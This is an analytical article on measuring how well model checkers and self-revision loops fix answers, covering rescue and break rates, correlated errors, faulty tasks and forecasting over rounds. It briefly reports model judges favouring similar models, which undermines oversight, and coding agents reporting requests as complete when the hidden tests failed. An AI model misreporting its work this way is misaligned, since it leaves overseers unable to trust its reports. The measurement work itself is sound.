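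Part of that advantage may arise because a strong model checking other families' answers also checks those of weaker solvers, whose mistakes are probably easier to find and leave more room for improvement. When it checks its own answers, it has only a strong solver's remaining mistakes to find. This is less of a concern in the medical experiment, which adjusts for differences between solvers.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that models reported in repeated reviews. Two sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, and sessions with different models shared 37–46%. Different models seem to find different problems, but the overlap can also be lower because one model reports more problems than the other, or more false ones.

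Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. In Tanveer's experiment, the reviewer from another model family missed more errors than self-review did, but led to higher final accuracy.

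A developer can measure the overlap in errors on graded cases. Two systems that each fail on 20% of questions would both fail on 4% if their errors were independent. Comparing the actual overlap with 4% is too harsh a test, because some questions are hard for every model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of overlapping mistakes that adjusts for chance agreement, and reports that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A developer choosing a checker can compare the options more directly by giving the same graded drafts to the solver's own model and to the candidate from another family.

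Suppose that of 100 wrong drafts, the solver's own model accepts 60 and the other model accepts 45, with 40 accepted by both. Then the solver's own model alone misses 20 errors, and the other model alone misses 5 (McNemar's test, *p* = 0.004). The other model catches more of this solver's errors, but it may just be stricter, so the developer also needs to count how many correct drafts each model rejects.

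To find out whether shared errors are the reason, each model should also judge the other's wrong drafts. If each accepts its own wrong drafts more often than the other's, the models miss different errors and each could usefully check the other. If one model accepts fewer wrong drafts from both solvers, it is the stricter or better checker, and the difference may have nothing to do with its model family.

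All of these counts depend on wrong answers, and a good solver produces few of them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) had only about 70 to 170 wrong answers in each set of 300 questions, so its estimates of how many errors a checker misses are less precise than those of the error rate itself. With a solver that is 95% accurate, collecting 100 wrong answers takes about 2,000 graded questions.

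## The cases neither pipeline solves

In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, 36 of the 100 problems stayed unsolved after review by gpt-oss-20b, and 39 stayed unsolved after self-review. gpt-oss-20b accepted the wrong draft in 21 of its 36 cases, while self-review did so in only 7 of its 39. In the other cases, the reviewer rejected the draft, but the final answer was still wrong.

An answer can stay wrong in both pipelines for at least five reasons:

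| Why the answer stays wrong | How to tell |
|---|---|
| The checker missed the error | Tell the solver that its answer is wrong, and see whether it can repair it |
| The checker flagged the error, but the solver didn't repair it | Look up the verdict, then give the solver more informative feedback |
| No candidate was right | Score every candidate, not just the one the checker chose |
| The task or its reference answer is faulty | Score the reference solution by the success rule, and have someone else attempt the task from its description |
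| The solver can't do the task with any feedback tried | Rule out a faulty task, then make the feedback more and more informative up to a fixed limit |

These reasons overlap. A checker may miss an error that the solver couldn't have repaired anyway, so better detection wouldn't change the outcome. The logs show only the first step that failed, so finding out whether improving that step would have helped requires an experiment.

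### Missed errors and unrepaired ones

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* replaces the checker with an oracle, whose verdicts are always right because they come from the reference answers. Five models answered 709 questions from MalAlgoQA, a mathematics test in which the model picks which of four explanations best fits a given answer. The oracle told each model whether its choice was right, without revealing the correct one, and the model could answer again. If an answer was still wrong after that, the repair step had failed, since the check was correct.

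A verdict of "wrong" helps the solver guess, because it rules out one answer. On a four-choice question, a solver that drops its wrong first answer and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time, so a repair rate of 33.3% is no evidence that the solver understood its mistake. With *m* options the guessing baseline is 1 / (*m* − 1), which is 100% on a yes-or-no question and close to zero when the answer can be any number.

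| Model | Wrong at first | Wrong answers repaired after the oracle's flag | Still wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 22.4% | 16.8% | 18.6% |
| Mistral Large | 25.0% | 17.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.9% | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1% | 37.2% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 41.3% | 3.1% |

Even with an oracle detecting every wrong answer, 59% to 83% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The models also had some ability to detect errors without the oracle. When they reviewed their own answers to these questions, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet accuracy hardly changed.

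Llama and Mistral did worse than guessing, which can happen when a solver ignores some of the flags. A model that changed its answer in half of the flagged cases, and guessed each time it did, would repair 16.7%, almost exactly the rate for these two models. A model that always switched but tended to pick another wrong option could produce the same figure, so the experimenter also has to record how often the answer changed.

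The results above the baseline are less certain. DeepSeek-R1 got only about 37 questions wrong, so the standard error of its repair rate could be as large as 8 points. Claude's standard error could be about 4 points, the same size as its lead over guessing. All five models are old, and the newer GPT-5 models took only the self-review test.

Stronger solvers sometimes repair a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which measures detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities, found that without an oracle, weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did. Its explanation is that stronger models make deeper mistakes. In the oracle experiment, the more accurate models generally repaired more of their errors. The two tests used different tasks, and only one had an oracle, so it is hard to say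 which pattern is more general.

The method of revision also affects how many problems stay unsolved. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares Token-ICS and Thought-ICS, two methods that structure the solver's reasoning differently. Both started from the same first answers and received the same perfect verdicts, with no hint of where the error was. On the hardest MATH problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 21% correct to 32% with Token-ICS and to 49% with Thought-ICS. Because the verdicts were perfect, no right answers were broken, and the unsolved share was 68% with Token-ICS and 51% with Thought-ICS.

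### When no candidate is right

A checker that chooses among candidates can get a question right only if at least one candidate is right, counting the baseline answer. The share of such questions is the ceiling on its accuracy, which a perfect checker would reach. Measuring this ceiling requires scoring every candidate.

Reitich's test of shuffling a judge's four candidates shows how this works. Its 200 problems fall into three groups, and the published rates give these counts of right answers:

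| Candidates | Problems | Baseline | Judge, baseline listed first | Judge, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 91 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Different, but none better than the baseline | 81 | 60 | 58 | 48 |
| Baseline wrong, at least one other right | 28 | 0 | 13 | 18 |
| **Total** | **200** | **148** | **159** | **154** |

The baseline was right on 148 of the 200 problems, and another candidate was right on 28 more, so a verifier choosing among the candidates could solve at most 176, or 88%. The other 24 problems had no right candidate.

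Shuffling helped in the 28 cases where switching from the baseline answer could improve the result, and hurt in the 81 where it could not. The judge switched more often in shuffled order, so it had more chances both to rescue wrong answers and to break correct ones.

| | Baseline listed first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 13 | 18 |
| Broken | 2 | 12 |
| Unsolved, no right candidate | 24 | 24 |
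| Unsolved, right candidate passed over | 15 | 10 |
| **Unsolved share** | **19.5%** | **17.0%** |
| **Accuracy** | **79.5%** | **77.0%** |

So shuffling lowered both the unsolved share and accuracy. The gap in accuracy is only five problems, which could easily be chance, but the arithmetic is the same for larger gaps. With the baseline listed first, a perfect judge would have gained another 17 right answers, 15 by choosing correct candidates that the actual judge passed over and two by keeping correct baseline answers that it replaced with wrong ones. Any further gain would require better candidates.

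Extra candidates raise the maximum accuracy a verifier can reach by choosing among them, but on multiple-choice questions some of that increase comes from lucky guesses. A solver that picks at random among four options will choose the right one at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time.

For coding agents, the best success rate a selector could reach can be well above that of an average attempt. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports results for ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, each chain building on one software project. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of the chains in an average attempt and 83.9% in at least one of eight attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 53.2% and 63.9%. A selector that always picked a successful attempt when there was one could therefore add about 17 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

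Language models probably can't select well enough to get close to that. When the ten models reviewed finished implementations of single requests, their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the right ones.

### Sampling until the checker accepts

Instead of choosing from a fixed set, a pipeline can keep sampling until the checker accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues predict the benefit with a quantity they call verifier gain:

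verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Precision is 54 / 66, or 81.8%, so the verifier gain over the solver's 60% is 21.8 points.

The calculation assumes that the solver has some chance of producing a right answer to each question. If that chance is 60% on every question, repeated sampling approaches 81.8%. But if the solver always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, sampling again gains nothing, even though the formula still gives a gain of 21.8 points. Sampling again also helps little when the chance of success is small. On a question that the solver gets right once in 100 attempts, this pipeline would end with a right answer only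 3% of the time, because the checker would usually accept a wrong one first.

Lu and colleagues compared the prediction with actual resampling for 144 pairs of solver and checker. The two were correlated, more closely with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore useful for ranking pairs. To predict how many unsolved cases will remain, a developer also needs to know how many questions the solver never gets right.

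The gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for factual recall. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, while checking an obscure fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it. Self-verification barely improved newer reasoning models' results, possibly because they had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The wrong answers that remain from these reasoning models have often passed one check already.

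### Faulty tasks

If the reference answer is wrong, a pipeline is marked correct only if it gives the same wrong answer. If a coding task's hidden tests require something that its description doesn't mention, the agent has to guess. Faulty graders can also leave a case unsolved, even when the task is sound.

Faulty tasks collect among the unsolved cases. If 5% of the tasks in a benchmark are faulty and both pipelines fail on 10%, up to half of the unsolved cases may be due to faulty tasks rather than to the solver or the checker. Cuadron and Gupta cite an audit by OpenAI that found defects in more than 16% of SWE-bench Verified, although it looked mainly at tasks that models often failed. They also cite another audit that found defects in roughly 30% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

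For their own benchmark they used three tests that other developers could copy:

1. The original developers' code had to pass every hidden test. This shows that a solution exists.
2. Models attempted each request from its description, starting from the developers' code. Two models together solved 78% of the requests. The researchers then looked for anything the tests required but the text left out in the remaining 22%, and rewrote those descriptions or kept them as hard but fair.
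3. Models from three families compared each description with its tests until all three accepted the same text.

The attempts in step 2 are the most informative, because the original code can pass tests that nobody could satisfy from the description alone. One success from the description is strong evidence that the task is sound. If every model fails, the task may be unsound or just difficult, so a person has to read it. Cases where several strong models give the same "wrong" answer are also worth checking, because the reference may be wrong or the models may share an error.

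### Repeating the verdict and saying more

Once the task has passed these tests, the remaining question is whether the solver lacks information or ability. Cuadron and Gupta investigated this with two agents, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. For each agent, they collected more than 800 cases in which it had reported a request as complete but the hidden tests failed. The agent was then told only that external verification had failed, and it tried again. If the repair failed too, it received the same message, up to eight times. In a separate experiment from the same starting points, the agent received a single message that also named the failing tests.

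| Share of failures repaired | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One bare rejection | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Two | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Four | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| Eight | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| One message naming the failing tests | 46.4% | 46.8% |

After eight rejections, 46% of GPT-5.6's failures and 41% of Kimi K3's were still unsolved. Bad luck can't explain this, because if each round had repaired 30% of the remaining failures, only about 6% would have been left. GPT-5.6 used a median of 78 model calls on the failures it didn't repair, compared with 16.5 on those it did.

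One message that named the failing tests did about as well as three or four bare rejections. The agent can therefore fix some of the failures that remain after a bare rejection if it is told which tests failed. Cuadron and Gupta don't report how many of the cases still unsolved after eight rounds the agents would have solved with that information, so the share these agents cannot solve could be well below 41–46%. Few real checkers have a complete set of hidden tests, though, and most could not give such precise feedback.

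Naming the tests had a larger advantage when the agent started the repair in a new conversation, with no memory of its earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures when the message named the tests, compared with 16.8% after one bare rejection and 28.8% after four. But naming the tests also led Claude to break a test of existing behaviour more often, in 12.0% of rounds compared with 7.2% after a bare rejection.

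More detail doesn't always produce more repairs. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied 120 runs of a small agent that gathers figures with tools and reports a total. Simple programs checked the arithmetic and whether the agent had made every required tool call. They flagged 55 of the 57 failed runs and none of the successful ones. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and tried several messages:

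| What the agent received | Flagged runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just another attempt | 16% |
| A request to check again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The name of the failed check and the values | 36% |

Only the 45% result remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and its lead over the 36% results is about five runs. But the values clearly didn't help much. The message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, but the agent repaired only about 20 runs altogether, so it must have failed in at least six cases where the message gave it the right answer.

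With the best message, 32 runs stayed unsolved. The checks had missed two of them and flagged the other 30, so a better detector could have rescued at most two.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave solvers the most help. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback after seeing the reference answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter hid the final answer, and the solver had up to ten rounds. This feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Even so, every model's accuracy levelled off below what it could have reached by using all the feedback.

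Another model then sorted the cases that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten rounds. Across four benchmarks, it attributed 63–100% of them to the solver failing to use feedback that was clear and accurate, 0–31% to poor feedback, and 0–7% to other problems such as ambiguous questions or answer formats. People who labelled a sample agreed with it 96% of the time. Some of the 100% figures come from AIME, which has so few problems that only a handful can have remained unsolved.

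Jiang and colleagues call the largest group "feedback resistance", but the records don't show whether a solver ignored good advice or couldn't follow it. Multiple-choice questions give better evidence, because a solver that tried a new option after each rejection would eventually get every question right without knowing the subject. The models kept returning to one or two options. Accuracy rose when Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 new answers each round and discarded those already rejected, so at least some of the cases that had looked impossible were failures to drop a bad answer.

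Failures at multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16 are closer to real inability. No model got more than 20% right after ten rounds, although some of the feedback was also faulty. Different models got stuck on largely different questions, so it makes sense to try another solver as a last test before calling a case unsolvable.

### A lower unsolved share with lower accuracy

If *p* is the baseline accuracy and *r* is the rescue rate, the unsolved share is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so it depends on the solver as well as the checker. A checker that rescues no errors leaves 5% of questions unsolved if the solver is 95% accurate. A checker that rescues 80% of errors leaves 10% unsolved if the solver is 50% accurate. The rescue rate also depends on the solver, because the solver has to act on the checker's feedback and correct the answer.

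Even for one solver and one set of questions, a lower unsolved share isn't always an improvement, because it leaves out the broken answers:

accuracy with the checker = 100% − unsolved share − broken share

Suppose a solver gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a developer tries two checkers, one that challenges few of the solver's answers and one that challenges nearly all of them.

| | Cautious checker | Aggressive checker |
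|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 60 | 120 |
| Broken | 10 | 150 |
| Unsolved | 140 (14%) | 80 (8%) |
| Right in the end | 850 (85%) | 770 (77%) |

The aggressive checker rescues twice as many answers and leaves far fewer unsolved, but accuracy is 8 points lower than with the cautious one and 3 points lower than with no checker. The Llama 2 model that Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained only on corrections is an extreme case. It left 1.1% of its wrong BoolQ answers unsolved but broke nearly all of its right ones.

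Solving more cases can also justify breaking some working answers. When Cuadron and Gupta sent ten agents a rejection with no details after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose for every agent, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The share of chains in which the agent broke a working test at some stage also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

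## Predicting a checker's effect on new tasks and over repeated rounds

On a finished test, the rescue and break rates reproduce the change in accuracy exactly, because they come from the same counts. A developer using them to predict how a checker will do on next month's tasks has to assume that the rates will stay the same. This is risky, because a change in the solver, the checker, the prompts or the mix of tasks can change both rates.

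### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose a developer tests a checker on 1,000 tasks, half of them easy and half hard:

| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Rescued | Broken | Rescue rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 50 | 30 | 9 | 60% | 2% |
| Hard | 250 | 250 | 25 | 25 | 10% | 10% |
| **All** | **700** | **300** | **55** | **34** | **18.3%** | **4.9%** |

The checker adds 2.1 points to accuracy. If the next batch contains only hard tasks, baseline accuracy will be 50%, and the gain predicted from the pooled rates in the last row will be 6.7 points. The actual gain will be zero, because rescues and breaks cancel out on hard tasks.

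Reitich measured errors of this kind in his experiment with Mistral and Llama 3.2. His 500 arithmetic problems were one of three sets, each with 100 problems at each of five depths, where a greater depth means more nested operations. The rates from two sets served to forecast how accurate Mistral would be on the third with Llama 3.2's solutions in view, and he repeated this with each set as the target. The average errors were:

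| Mix of depths in the target set | One pooled pair of rates | Separate rates for each depth |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| A single depth | 7.1 points | 3.8 points |
| The worst single depth in each set | 14.1 points | 9.9 points |

The pooled rates gave accurate forecasts for the original mix partly because forecasts that were too high at some depths offset forecasts that were too low at others. When the mix changed, separate rates roughly halved the average error. Some error remained because each separate rate was estimated from fewer cases.

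A real forecast would probably be less accurate than these. Reitich changed the mix by reweighting problems he already had, so the problems within each depth stayed the same. He also used the target set's true baseline accuracy, which a developer can't know before scoring the new tasks. If *p* is baseline accuracy, *r* the rescue rate and *b* the break rate, the net effect is *r* − *p*(*r* + *b*), so an error in *p* shifts the forecast gain by *r* + *b* times that error. At the rates measured for Mistral on one of the sets (*r* = 80.4%, *b* = 5.8%), a 5-point error in *p* would shift the forecast gain by 4.3 points.

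A rough forecast can be good enough for a decision. When the models swapped roles, the rates from two sets predicted that seeing Mistral's solutions would lower Llama 3.2's accuracy at every depth of the third set. Average accuracy was 84.9% when Llama 3.2 didn't see those solutions and 64.9% when it always did.

Real tasks rarely come with difficulty labels. On GSM8K, Reitich had Llama 3.2 write two candidate answers to each of the 1,319 problems and Qwen 2.5 choose between them. He then looked for groups with different rates, using six features of the problem text, such as its length and how many numbers it contains. Changing the mix of short and long problems moved the forecast by about half a point, well below the 2 to 3 points of noise in groups of that size.

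Of the six features, the number of sentences best separated the problems where the checker's choice helped from those where it hurt. The choice raised accuracy on problems with up to five sentences and lowered it from 53.7% to 51.5% on the 134 problems with six or more. That drop is weak evidence for turning the checker off on long problems, because the published rates correspond to only two rescues and five breaks (*p* = 0.45) and Reitich picked this feature after looking at all six.

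### Why rescue rates of two solvers are hard to compare

Each solver's rescue rate is measured only on its own errors, as is the detection rate of an agent that checks itself. A strong solver's errors are probably harder to repair, so its rescue rate can be lower than a weak solver's even if it would repair errors just as well on any given problem.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gives an example. Three models answered the same 500 multi-step word problems from GSM8K and then tried to correct their own wrong answers:

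| Model | Baseline accuracy | Rescued after one review | 95% interval | Rescued within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% | 60.8% |

The paper attributes the most accurate model's lower rate to "error depth", meaning that strong models misread problems or reason wrongly, while weak ones make arithmetic slips that are easy to fix.

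Chance alone could account for the difference after one review. The two weaker models together rescued 88 of 316 answers (28%), while DeepSeek rescued 5 of 30 (17%), and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap after three rounds is much too large to attribute to chance, so DeepSeek's failures seem to have been harder to repair.

But DeepSeek's failures may have been harder to repair only because the problems were harder. Suppose that every model repairs 40% of its failures on easy problems and 10% of those on hard ones. If DeepSeek failed on 6 easy and 24 hard problems, it would rescue about 5 of 30. If GPT-3.5 failed on 94 easy and 74 hard problems, it would rescue about 45 of 168. These invented numbers reproduce both rates measured after one review, even though they assume that the models are equally good at correcting themselves.

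The evidence for error depth is a breakdown by type of mistake. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's labelled errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. However, each model labelled its own mistakes, and Claude identified only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong. The labels also can't cover all of DeepSeek's 30 errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to the 44% reported for misread problems. The three DeepSeek percentages would fit a sample of nine errors.

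Even correct labels would not settle the question, since harder problems may cause more reasoning errors. A better test would compare the models only on problems that all three got wrong, or give all three the same wrong solutions to repair. Either test would also need to include correct solutions, because the paper does not report break rates, which are needed to forecast whether a review would raise accuracy.

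### How the instruction changes the rates

Rates can change even when the solver and the questions stay the same. Zhang had 11 models review the same first answers to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions under five instructions. The neutral instruction asked the model to check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, one more firmly than the other, and two encouraged it to switch.

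All five instructions lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Firmer instructions to switch added more breaks than rescues.

Firmer instructions could have produced this result without making the models worse at choosing which answers to change. Zhang counts rescues and breaks as shares of all questions, and most models get more than 80% of BoolQ right at first. If a model starts at 85% and an instruction makes it switch another 10% each of its right and wrong answers, that adds 8.5 breaks and only 1.5 rescues per 100 questions. Accuracy on BoolQ still falls, but the same instruction could raise accuracy on a harder test.

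### Choosing which answers to revise

A pipeline can review only some answers by using a gate, a small model that predicts from the first answer whether to run the review. Zhang trained gates on signals such as the solver's confidence and whether its output had the right format. Because the gate runs before the review, it also saves the computation that skipped reviews would have used.

A gate has to beat two simpler policies, never revising and always revising. Its gain over never revising is the rescues it lets through minus the breaks it lets through. Its gain over always revising is the breaks it blocks minus the rescues it blocks. Comparing a gate only with the unrevised answers would credit it with improvements that come from the review itself.

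Zhang's results include every pattern. Corr2Cause is a yes-or-no test of whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
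| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate made a harmful review useful, letting through 276 rescues and 106 breaks. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, it blocked a 27.6-point gain that the developer could have had by revising everything.

For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from the review. Zhang's counts imply that the gate blocked 20 of the 44 breaks and 12 of the 381 rescues, for a net gain of eight answers over always revising. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.22, so this gain could be due to chance.

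Zhang treats all the gating results as exploratory. The surviving records don't show that every gate's settings were fixed in advance and tested on separate questions, and some earlier versions of the training code chose thresholds using the data supplied for validation. Both problems could make the gates look better than they would be on new questions. Even in these results, the policy selected for each model and test did worse than never revising in 10 of 82 cases.

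### Forecasting repeated rounds

Some pipelines review an answer several times. If every round rescues the same share *r* of the wrong answers and breaks the same share *b* of the right ones, a developer can measure one round and calculate the rest. Let *A*ₜ be accuracy after *t* rounds. The answers that are right after the next round are the right ones that survive it plus the wrong ones it rescues:

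*A*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *b*)*A*ₜ + *r*(1 − *A*ₜ)

Accuracy stops changing when the two flows balance, so that *r*(1 − *A*) = *bA*. Solving for *A* gives:

long-run accuracy = *r* / (*r* + *b*)

Call this value *L*. Subtracting *L* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *r* − *b*:

*A*ₜ = *L* + (1 − *r* − *b*)ᵗ × (*A*₀ − *L*)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* from the rates they defined earlier in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. The formula describes a two-state Markov chain, in which each answer moves between "right" and "wrong" with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

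With the GSM8K rates from that paper (44.9% rescued and 8.3% broken for Llama3-8B, 23.9% and 3.2% for GPT-4 Turbo), the formula forecasts:

| Forecast accuracy | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 88.2% |

Long-run accuracy doesn't depend on the solver's starting accuracy. A review leaves accuracy unchanged if it is already at the long-run value, so accuracy rises every round if it starts below that value and falls every round if it starts above. If *r* + *b* is greater than 1, accuracy instead alternates between above and below the long-run value.

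In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng turn the same condition into a rule to iterate only when *r* / *b* is greater than *A* / (1 − *A*). If *r* and *b* are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy approaches the level where the two ratios are equal without crossing it, so the rule gives the same answer in every round. To use the rule to decide when to stop, a developer would have to remeasure the rates as the rounds continue.

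The formula can also apply to a single hard question that a model attempts repeatedly. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out that if *r* is greater than *b*, most answers will eventually be right, even when each check is unreliable.

### Do the rates stay constant?

Rescue rates will usually fall over the rounds if some errors are easier to repair than others. Suppose a solver has 100 wrong answers, 50 of them repairable and 50 not. Each round rescues 60% of the repairable answers that are still wrong, and no right answers break. The overall rescue rate is 30% in the first round, 17% in the second and 8% in the third. Applying the formula to the first round alone would give a forecast that all 100 answers eventually become right, but the 50 unrepairable ones never will. Cuadron and Gupta saw a slowdown that fits this pattern when they repeatedly rejected coding agents' work.

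Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that forecasts from a single round closely followed the actual accuracy curves over five rounds. They tested eight models on eight sets of questions. For Llama3-8B, they also tracked the two rates, which stayed nearly constant. In another test, they varied the share of correct first answers from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level each time.

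The experiment's design makes constant rates across rounds more likely, because the model saw only its latest answer in each round. A solver that also sees earlier answers and criticism might respond differently in round five than in round one. The experiment tested only models reviewing their own work, without outside feedback.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found a less stable pattern in a pipeline that stops as soon as the model accepts its own answer. Among the answers still under review, the share of right ones that the model accepted fell sharply over the rounds, while the share of wrong ones that it flagged rose. This could happen without the model becoming stricter, because right answers that it readily accepts leave the loop early, and those that remain are increasingly ones it tends to flag. A developer who measured false flags only in the first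 round would underestimate the risk of them in later rounds.

Over the whole process, this pipeline corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. The paper concludes that the pipeline fixes more answers than it breaks, but at these rates this is true only when baseline accuracy is below about 73%.

### Combining two different checks

When a pipeline has two different steps, a developer may want to measure each separately and calculate their joint effect. If the first has rates *r*₁ and *b*₁ and the second has *r*₂ and *b*₂, then:

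combined rescue rate = *r*₁(1 − *b*₂) + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂

combined break rate = *b*₁(1 − *r*₂) + (1 − *b*₁)*b*₂

A wrong answer counts as rescued after two steps if the first step repaired it and the second left it right, or if the first failed to repair it and the second succeeded. The formulas assume that the second step is equally likely to break any right answer, whether or not the first step rescued it. But an answer that the first step rescued probably belongs to a harder problem and may be easier to break.

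Reitich tested this assumption on his three sets of problems, adding 100 pairs of linear equations to each. Mistral answered each problem after being shown Llama 3.2's solution, and Qwen 2.5 then replaced each answer it judged wrong. When he took all measurements on the same problems, the combined probabilities differed from the directly measured ones by 0.02 to 0.06 on average and by 0.13 at most.

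Forecasts for new problems again depended on the type of task. On one held-out set, a single pair of rates pooled across groups overestimated final accuracy by 12.1 points on the linear equations and by 10.7 points on the deepest arithmetic problems. Separate rates for each group cut these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points and reduced the error in all six groups. The experiment combined two different operations once, so it provides little evidence about whether one operation's rates stay constant over many rounds.

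*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rates separately for each question rather than by group. It trains small networks on earlier runs to predict a question's baseline accuracy, rescue rate (*r*) and break rate (*b*). The system skips revision if the predicted baseline accuracy is at least *r* / (*r* + *b*) plus a margin for error. This could handle a changing mix of tasks well, but only if the networks still predict accurately on the new tasks.

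### A pilot before deployment

A developer can find out how far to trust a forecast by making one and checking it before deployment:

1. **Sample tasks** that resemble the ones the system will receive. Choose the groups in advance, using features that will be visible before anyone knows the right answer, such as the subject or the type of request. Set aside part of the sample at random.
2. **Fix the setup**, including both models, all prompts and the number of rounds. Run the baseline and checked pipelines on the rest of the sample.
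3. **Measure baseline accuracy and both rates in each group.** About 100 wrong answers put a rescue rate within 10 points or so of its true value, and the break rate needs enough right answers too. Merge groups that are too small.
4. **Forecast the net effect** by calculating it for each group and weighting the results by the expected mix of tasks.
5. **Score the cases set aside** and compare the actual change with the forecast, both overall and by group.

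In the example of easy and hard tasks, the net effect was 4.2 points on easy tasks and zero on hard ones. If the developer expects 20% easy and 80% hard tasks, the forecast gain is 0.2 × 4.2, or about 0.8 points. With the pooled rates, the developer would have forecast a gain of 4.9 points, which might have been enough to justify paying for the checker.

The cases set aside should also have the expected mix, or the developer should reweight them to match it. Otherwise the check may miss errors that appear only when the mix changes. If separate rates for each group predict these cases no better than pooled rates, the groups probably don't capture the differences that matter, and the simpler pooled forecast is preferable.

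If a pipeline will run for several rounds, the pilot needs several rounds too, so that the developer can see whether the rates change from round to round. A gate needs its own test on the held-out cases, comparing it with both never revising and always revising. If the developer adjusts a prompt or threshold after seeing those results, the next test needs new cases.
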